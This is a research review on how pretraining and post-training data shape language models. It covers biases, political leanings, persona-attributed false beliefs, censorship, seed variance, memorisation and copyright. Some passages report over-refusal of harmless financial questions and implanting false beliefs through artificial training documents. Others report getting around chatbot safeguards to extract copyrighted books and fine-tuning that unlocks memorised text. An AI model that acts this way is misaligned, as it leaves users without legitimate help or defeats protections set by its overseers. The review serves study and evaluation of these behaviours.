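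In one study, researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B (an ancestor of Olmo 3) and Google's T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples. Tulu-2 contains conversations with an assistant, while Flan contains short tasks of more than a thousand kinds. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question and a slanted one, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent bias.

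If the examples determined the biases, models trained on the same examples should have similar scores. If pretraining determined them, models built from the same pretrained model should have similar scores instead.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Example answers | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
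| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. Only the grouping by pretrained model did significantly better than chance. When the researchers compared the models on thousands of individual scenarios, both groupings did significantly better than chance, but the grouping by pretrained model still scored higher, at 0.066 compared with 0.034. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

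Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that the examples only adjust them. The comparison supports this ranking, but a score of 0.104 still means a lot of overlap. OLMo and T5 also have different network designs, so the experiment does not show that their documents alone caused the difference.

Later training brought out a bias in OLMo and T5, but the pretrained models largely determined its direction. One test measures how much a conclusion's believability sways a model when it judges logical arguments. Before post-training, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two models' sets of training examples, most versions of OLMo still scored negative and most versions of T5 still scored positive.

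### Political positions before and after

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for politics. It samples documents from each stage of Olmo 3's training, leaving out code and mathematics, and uses other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

They then asked the Olmo 3 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one calling for free childcare. The statements covered eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. To even out the effects of wording and chance, they phrased each statement in 72 ways and drew 30 answers to each. They measured the documents' position on each issue as $(S - O)/(S + O)$, where $S$ is the number of documents in support and $O$ the number opposed.

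| Stage of training | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 0.92 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 0.96 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 0.93 |

The first two correlations use the positions of the base model, which the researchers tested after midtraining. The post-training documents contained less political content, but it was more one-sided. In the example answers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, compared with less than two to one in the pretraining data.

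The model's answers leaned the same way at every stage, for instance towards more welfare spending and environmental protection and against stricter migration policy. Post-training changed how strongly they leaned. Base models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, so part of that change may come from the model getting better at answering questions.

The correlations are high, but each is based on only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for midtraining runs from 0.59 to 0.98. We also can't tell from them which documents mattered. Ceron and colleagues examined the corpora of two other models, Falcon2 and Pythia, and found that the positions in all the pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Olmo 3 would probably match the others' documents almost as well as its own. The researchers stress that they have not shown cause and effect.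 Doing so would require changing the documents and retraining the model.

### A fact or a character's belief

Post-training also gives the assistant a name, and documents may contain claims about an assistant with that name. Suppose a model is trained on the claim that Qwen3 wrongly believes chlorine gas is safe. It could learn only that Qwen3 makes this mistake, or start making the mistake whenever it answers as Qwen3.

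The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* uses the chlorine example to explain this question, but one of its authors later clarified that they never tested it. Their experiments mostly used more obscure errors. In one, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on artificial documents according to which Qwen mistakenly thinks that a certain group of enzymes can work without lipoic acid.

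Each experiment used about 20,000 such documents, mixed with twice as many ordinary web pages. The researchers then asked eight questions about Qwen's supposed error and eight about the subject itself, under five conditions. They used system prompts to tell the model that it was Qwen in two conditions, to tell it that it was Claude in one, and to ask it to role-play Qwen in another. They used no system prompt in the last.

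Under all five conditions, the model had learned that Qwen makes the error. It made the error more often when the prompt said it was Qwen, and most often when asked to role-play. The researchers published these rates only as graphs. In one pair of answers they chose for contrast, the model said the enzymes can function without lipoic acid when answering as Qwen, and that they cannot when answering as Claude. So it had learned both the true fact and the character's mistake, and the system prompt affected which one it used.

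The effect was weaker when the mistake could hurt someone. One set of documents described Qwen as believing that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only under industrial conditions, though it can form at room temperature. Under the Qwen prompts, the model adopted this error less than the harmless one. For the claim that eating laundry detergent pods is safe, only the role-play prompt had much effect. Some harmless errors were also exceptions. The model said that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often when called Claude as when called Qwen, and it hardly adopted a false claim about haemoglobin.

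In another experiment, researchers taught the model facts from 2025 along with the true statement that Qwen3's training data ends in October 2024. A model that only predicted what Qwen3 would say should decline to answer questions about those facts.

| System prompt | Refused to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Qwen, short | 5% |
| Qwen, long | 6% |
| Role-play Qwen | 17% |

The differences go in the expected direction but are small. The long prompt also gives a cutoff date of January 2025 and tells the model to admit that limit, so its 6% refusal rate may come from following instructions. Before the model learned the facts, it refused 36% to 56% of the time. Whether the model knew an answer therefore affected refusals much more than whether the character was supposed to know it.

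The researchers consider the overall result negative because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They also say the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen in the documents. When they put documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model repeated that Qwen had the false belief but did not adopt the belief itself.

### System prompts, retrieved pages and filters

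A system prompt is outside the model's weights, so changing it can alter a chatbot's behaviour overnight without any training. CSET mentions that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, once kept bringing up conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa because someone had tampered with its system prompt. Another model's leaked prompt included an instruction never to talk about goblins, presumably to suppress the habit the model had picked up in post-training.

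When a model can search the web, its answer can also depend on a page written after training ended. Many services add filters, which are separate programs that check the question, the retrieved text or the answer and can block the response.

These layers can interact. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 of these questions as "high risk" when the researchers used Moonshot's own service, but answered all 20 when they sent identical requests through an intermediary. Across the Chinese models, the main trigger for refusals was the name of a Chinese political leader in the retrieved text, even though the questions were purely financial. Such refusals made up only 0.08% of all attempts in the final results.

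### DeepSeek's refusals

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. Filters on DeepSeek's website are part of the cause, but not all of it. CSET attributed the refusals to the software around the model because, it said, they disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently.

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded what five Chinese chatbot services sent to a user's browser (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They asked 80 questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and repeated each of these 240 prompts five times. DeepSeek's filters blocked 88 of the 240 at least once. Most blocks came during the answer, but some came before the model wrote anything and some after a web search.

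In the last case, the browser often received nearly all of the model's answer before a separate program replaced it on the screen with an error message. The question "Who is the leader of China?" regularly led to such a block, apparently because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name.

But filters explain only part of R1's censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three models from other companies did not treat as unsafe. R1 refused 2.7% of these prompts outright and answered the other 97.3% with stock statements favourable to China, given without its usual written reasoning. The researchers report that R1 still does this when people run it privately.

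The collection includes only prompts that R1 had censored, so it does not show how often R1 censors in general. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. They then used Microsoft's Azure service to give the original 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. Even without DeepSeek's website filters, V3 gave a stock answer or a refusal to 13.4% of the prompts.

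People who claim that the refusals vanish may have run a different model. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples from R1. These are much easier to run on ordinary hardware, and people often call them R1 too. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of the smaller models' responses to the same prompts.

But a small model can learn to censor from very few examples. When the researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, a student model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. So the near absence of censorship in DeepSeek's small models probably means their training examples contained little of it.

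Albergotti (2026) reports a similar case in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. DeepSeek V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. The American company CTGT trained a model for financial work on V4 Flash's outputs, and that model said there was evidence of the camps. CTGT did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over, and the case involves only one pair of models.

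Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, conclude that training data alone cannot explain why Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than foreign models do. They asked nine models 145 such questions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused about 36% of them in Chinese, while GPT-4o refused none. The pretraining corpus presumably includes many documents that Chinese censors had already approved. If those documents were the main cause, refusals should depend heavily on the language of the question, but the gap between Chinese and English within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Because Pan and Xu reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, their test cannot show whether the refusals came from the weights or from filters.

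Language has a larger effect on some models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a US government test from late 2025, an earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% when tested in English.

Tests that count only refusals can miss much of this. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that refusals in one family of models fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while answers slanted towards the party's view became more common. Frank also removed the censorship from four models. Three then gave accurate answers, so the facts they had learned in pretraining were still in their weights. The fourth often named the wrong historical event, apparently because its knowledge of the facts was entangled with the censorship.

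## How the same documents can produce different models

Two models trained on exactly the same documents will usually get similar test scores but give different answers to many individual questions. Changing the random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training documents. Even with the same seed, computer chips can round the results of their arithmetic differently from one training run to the next. After training, sampling can make even a single model answer the same prompt in different ways.

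### Fifty training runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the random seed by repeating the training of Pythia, a set of research models with a public corpus. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this made ten models of each size, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

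In nearly all the runs, test scores started to rise at about the same stage of training and ended close together for models of the same size. The exceptions were two runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss jumped suddenly during training and test scores dropped. Statistics of the weights had begun to look unusual long before that, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict a run's final score reliably.

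The models agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If the questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

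### Stable averages, unstable answers

Models trained on the same corpus can have similar average scores even when they answer individual questions differently. As an invented example, suppose that every model trained on a certain corpus gets the same 400 questions right on a 1,000-question test and the same 200 wrong. Each model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 400 right. The table also shows a 30-question test with the same proportions.

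| Questions in the test | Average score | Standard deviation between models | Questions that only one of two models gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 1.0 point | 20% |
| 30 | 60% | 5.8 points | 20% |

On the long test, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so the models' scores barely vary, but any two models still differ on about 200 questions.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), which concerns later training, gives an example in which models trained with two different seeds both reach 60% accuracy, but only 20% of their predictions overlap. On a test of ten questions, this would happen if one model got questions 1 to 6 right and the other got questions 5 to 10 right. Models with higher accuracy can disagree less. Two models that each have accuracy $a$ must both be right on at least $2a - 1$ of the questions, so if both score 95%, they must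 agree on at least 90%.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models had different initial weights but went through the same data in the same order. These are some of their final scores:

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
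| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

As in the invented example, the scores vary more on shorter tests.

In a 2025 paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu reports larger differences among models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores varied with the seed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores varied by 8 or 9 points on two tests that require a model to retrieve details from a document in its prompt. The variation was similar when only the initial weights changed.

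These figures seem to describe the whole range of scores, which is wider than a standard deviation, so they conflict less with the 7-billion-parameter results than they first appear to. Allen-Zhu warns that a 2-point gain at this scale is often due to chance. Gao and colleagues found a gain of only one point from source labels, although labels helped at every model size they tried.

Refusals follow a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models' refusal rates on individual prompts. The average correlation was 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 between runs with different seeds on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. The data explained about half of the variance in how often models refused overall, though this is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 12% to 70%).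 The choice of documents therefore seems to have mattered much more for how often models refused than for which prompts they refused.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) found a similar order inside models. It measured how much attention each token in a text receives and compared these profiles between models. Average agreement was 0.97 between a base model and its post-trained version, 0.82 between Pythia models with different seeds, and 0.76 between models from different companies trained on different data. The Pythia comparison used longer texts, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

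### Where the predictions differ

Multiple-choice tests show whether two models pick the same option, but not how similar their probabilities are. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

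where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. If one model gives Canberra 75% and Sydney 25%, and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.13 with natural logarithms.

The models started with almost uniform predictions. Between updates 16 and 256 they became much more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. Then they started to use context, and they grew apart until about update 2,000. They were all getting better at predicting the text, but in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

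The models' predictions were most similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". They were less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. So two models with similar grammar may still differ on the words that carry most of a sentence's content. The comparison used only 4,662 tokens of English text and models with at most 410 million parameters.

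### Why small differences grow

Changing either the initial weights or the data order has almost as much effect as changing both. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each kind of change.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.0076 |
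| Data order | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two effects were independent and added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. With only five runs per row, the figures are too rough to show which change matters more. All three are tiny, since a change of 0.008 in the loss alters the typical probability of a token by less than 1%.

Models with such similar losses can still make different mistakes. When Kim and colleagues combined five models by averaging their raw scores, the average result on three multiple-choice tests rose from 58.5 to 63.0, whereas averaging five identical models would have left it unchanged.

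Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions on the same data in the same order with no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to a different final network. The effect weakened rapidly when they made the change later.

The researchers tested whether two networks were really different by gradually blending the weights of one into those of the other. If the loss rises during the blending, the networks have reached separate solutions. The language model experiments covered only further training of existing models, so they do not measure the effect in pretraining.

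Rounding can cause the small change. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also divide long sums into parts, and the result can depend on the order in which they add the parts.

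Pretraining can produce noticeably different models even when the documents, their order and the initial weights are all the same. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found this when they trained a model with 1 billion parameters twice more from its original seed, which kept all three the same. After post-training, the average correlation between the three runs' refusal rates was 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 they found between different seeds on that corpus and far below the 0.985 between copies of one run. The correlation between the two new runs was only 0.851, although they used the same hardware and software as each other.

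Developers can prevent this by making every calculation repeatable down to the last bit, as Kim and colleagues did for most of their runs.

### One model, different answers

Rounding also affects finished models. The same prompt often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. A server handles requests in batches, whose size varies with how many people are using the service. The size of a batch can change how the chip divides its sums, and therefore how the results are rounded. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main cause of the variation. The lab points out that the same batch normally gives exactly the same result every time, contrary to the common explanation that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order.

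The lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post about the work. All the outputs began with the same 102 tokens.

A rounding error can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's next word was either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software therefore picked different words, and the rest of each answer followed from that choice.

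Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or less than three of the 30 questions. Models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less, presumably because they had fewer chances to diverge. With 32-bit calculations, the reasoning model's accuracy did not vary.

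LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes the effect of batch size on a model's answers but runs about 34% slower on average. The software also lets users fix the sampling seed, so they can repeat an answer at temperatures above zero.

Without a fixed seed, sampling makes results vary even on identical hardware. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on two mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions. On the 30-question test, one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

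### From small models to large ones

Few developers pretrain a large model more than once to see how much the result varies. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers seldom repeat runs with different seeds, even when comparing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues report that each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100 AI chip.

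Stable averages seem to carry over to larger models, at least up to 7 billion parameters, and large effects tend to survive a change of seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model with 3 billion parameters benefits from brief training on artificial data before it starts on ordinary text. The large gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA appeared with all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have suggested that the artificial data either hurt or helped. Even without the artificial data, scores on that test differed by 1.6 points between seeds.

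It is less clear whether individual answers become more stable as models grow. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike late in training, so studies of small models may overstate how much larger ones differ. But for refusals, the correlation between separate runs on the same corpus showed no strong trend with size. It was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. The best models must agree on most test questions because they answer most of them correctly, but their open-ended answers can still differ.

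## What an output shows about its sources

People often want to reason in the other direction, from something a chatbot wrote to the documents behind it. A newspaper may suspect that developers trained a model on its articles, or a scientist may suspect that a model has picked up an unpublished idea. An output is evidence that a model read a source (that is, trained on it) only so far as the output is likelier if the model read the source than if it did not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

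$$\frac{P(\text{read} \mid \text{output})}{P(\text{not read} \mid \text{output})} = \frac{P(\text{read})}{P(\text{not read})} \times \frac{P(\text{output} \mid \text{read})}{P(\text{output} \mid \text{not read})}$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, before seeing any output, we think there is a 50% chance a model read a certain essay. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

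| Output | Probability if the model read the essay | Probability if it did not | Chance that it read the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a common opinion found in the essay | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Does not state that opinion | 0.70 | 0.75 | 48% |
| Reproduces a long passage exactly | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 99.99% |
| Does not reproduce the passage | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 49.7% |

The opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, because a model can learn a common opinion from many other documents. The exact passage has a ratio of 10,000. If we had started from a 1% chance that the model was trained on the document, instead of 50%, the opinion would raise it to 1.2% and the passage to 99%. If the model didn't produce the opinion or the passage, our estimate would hardly change, since models usually don't repeat what they were trained on.

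The hard part is estimating how likely the output would be if the model had not been trained on the source. This estimate has to cover every other way the output could arise, including copies of the text elsewhere, a web search, the wording of the prompt and chance.

### Exact passages

Researchers have measured that probability for exact passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. Even a model that gave every correct token a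 probability of 90% would have only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right.

To see what happens by chance, the researchers ran the same test with Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training cutoff. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$). A passage that barely meets the 0.1% threshold is therefore more than a trillion times as likely as any of those passages.

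But text that matches a book may have come from another source. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Phi 4 could reproduce a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and Phi 4's training data very likely included them from other sources. For those passages, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that Phi 4 would be about as likely to reproduce them whether or not it had been trained on Coates's book.

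A model can also be trained on a whole book and still be able to reproduce almost none of it. The three models below were all trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both novels. The table gives the share of each novel that is in passages each model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | *Harry Potter*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
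|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but that average is a poor guide to how much of any one book it had memorised.

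Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing books, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards.

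These figures are the best results from single runs with different settings, so they aren't a ranking of the companies. The researchers also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their tests on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A chatbot that will not repeat a book may still have it stored. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that GPT-4o normally reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from any of 81 copyrighted books. After further training on a writing task, GPT-4o and two other commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. The further training used other books, so it did not supply the text. Training on machine-written stories instead had little effect, which suggests that training on real books made it easier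 for the models to produce text they had already stored.

The percentages count any match of five or more words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. When the further training used a different author's books, matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the total. Some of those will be ordinary phrases, though the rate expected by chance, estimated from control tests, was well below the results. Longer matches are much harder to explain as coincidence, and matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

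Liu and colleagues also tried to rule out quotations on the web as the source. They searched two web collections totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, and 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither. All but one of the 81 books appear in known pirate libraries. These findings make it more likely that the models trained on whole books, but the companies' own corpora are private and may include copies of the passages that the two collections lack.

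Searching only for exact text can miss memorised passages too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact passage had a probability of zero, while versions within a few small edits of it had a combined probability of 86.3%.

### Which passages models memorise

Repetition is the main cause of memorisation. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models rarely memorise text with few duplicates, and memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. Larger models also memorise more.

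These causes are hard to separate in an ordinary corpus, where a much-copied sentence may also be easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data at random, between 0 and 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the models memorised less when the rest of the corpus was larger. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the smaller models did.

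Memorisation also depended on when the copies appeared in training. The finished model had not memorised them when they all appeared in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Hedderich (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that, in the Pythia models, updates on other text counteract the memorisation of some passages, which then need many repetitions to remain memorised.

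Wei and colleagues found little difference between passages from popular and unpopular old books when they controlled the number of copies. *Harry Potter*'s fame may therefore matter mostly because people have copied and quoted it so often.

Exact reproduction is also a less sensitive measure than the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a detectable change in the loss, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. Someone who can see only a chatbot's answers will miss some of what a developer could detect from its probabilities.

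### Memorisation in court

Copyright cases involve more than whether a model was trained on a work. Cooper and colleagues list three questions: whether training on copyrighted text is legal, whether the model counts as a copy, and whether its outputs do. In the United States, much depends on fair use, which permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. That month, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges found the authors had not brought convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their books. This fits Cooper and colleagues' results for *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was one of those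 suing Meta. Neither decision settles the matter for other models or books, because each depended on the facts before the court, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses.

A German court went further in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, an organisation that licenses music. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

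The largest American dispute combines lawsuits by *The New York Times*, other news organisations and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let important parts of the news organisations' case continue. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein held that the organisations' many examples of copied outputs helped make it plausible that users were infringing copyright.

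In September 2026, the *Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked for a ruling without a full trial (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers said the companies had taken 10.8 million articles (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). OpenAI also said that at most 0.00007% of conversations contained text copied from the books of authors suing it, typically a few dozen words (MLex, *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims*, 2026).

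The two sides' numbers are compatible because they measure different things. A rate of one copy in about 830,000 conversations is good evidence of how often ordinary users receive copied articles, but poor evidence of what the model has stored. Few users ask for old news stories, and OpenAI's output filter makes copied text rare whether or not the model has memorised it. Logs from before the filter are therefore more informative. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of them in March 2026.

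In a proposed brief supporting fair use from late October 2026, the law professor Matthew Sag argued that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026)). Cooper and colleagues think the case for holding a developer responsible is stronger when a simple prompt produces a copy than when someone has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one.

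### Finding the documents behind an answer

Attribution methods try to identify the training documents that an output depends on. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "depends on". A document may have helped produce the model's behaviour, or it may merely support what the output says. For example, an encyclopedia article can support an answer that the model learned from a forum.

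The simplest way to look for an output's sources is to search the training data for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It works only because the institute publishes that data. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the answer would have been different without that document, especially if a thousand others contain the same words. The search also misses facts that the model has rephrased.

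Influence estimates address the causal question more directly. The ideal experiment would train the model again without a document and compare the two models' answers, but this costs far too much for every document. It would also have to be repeated with several seeds, because answers change between training runs even when the documents do not. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, describe cheaper approximations. One of them, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training:

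$$I(D, Q) = \sum_k \eta_k \; g_D^{(k)} \cdot g_Q^{(k)}$$

Here $g_D^{(k)}$ and $g_Q^{(k)}$ are the gradients of the document and the answer in the $k$th saved copy, and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The score is high when an update on the document would have made the answer more likely, as in the earlier experiments on reliable and unreliable tags.

Nishida and colleagues cite research on pretraining which found that influential documents often do not contain the fact in question, though the difference between influential documents and those stating the fact shrank as models grew. They also cite a comparison in which no single method was best at every task.

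A good way to check an attribution method is to remove the documents it picks out. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment that ranked documents by their influence on a small model's toxic outputs. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while removing half reduced it by 33% and damaged the model's general ability. The scores had not separated toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After the researchers corrected for this and targeted individual tokens instead, toxicity fell four- to ten-fold. The influence scores therefore contained useful information, but a list of the most influential documents would have been a poor guide to the cause of the toxicity.

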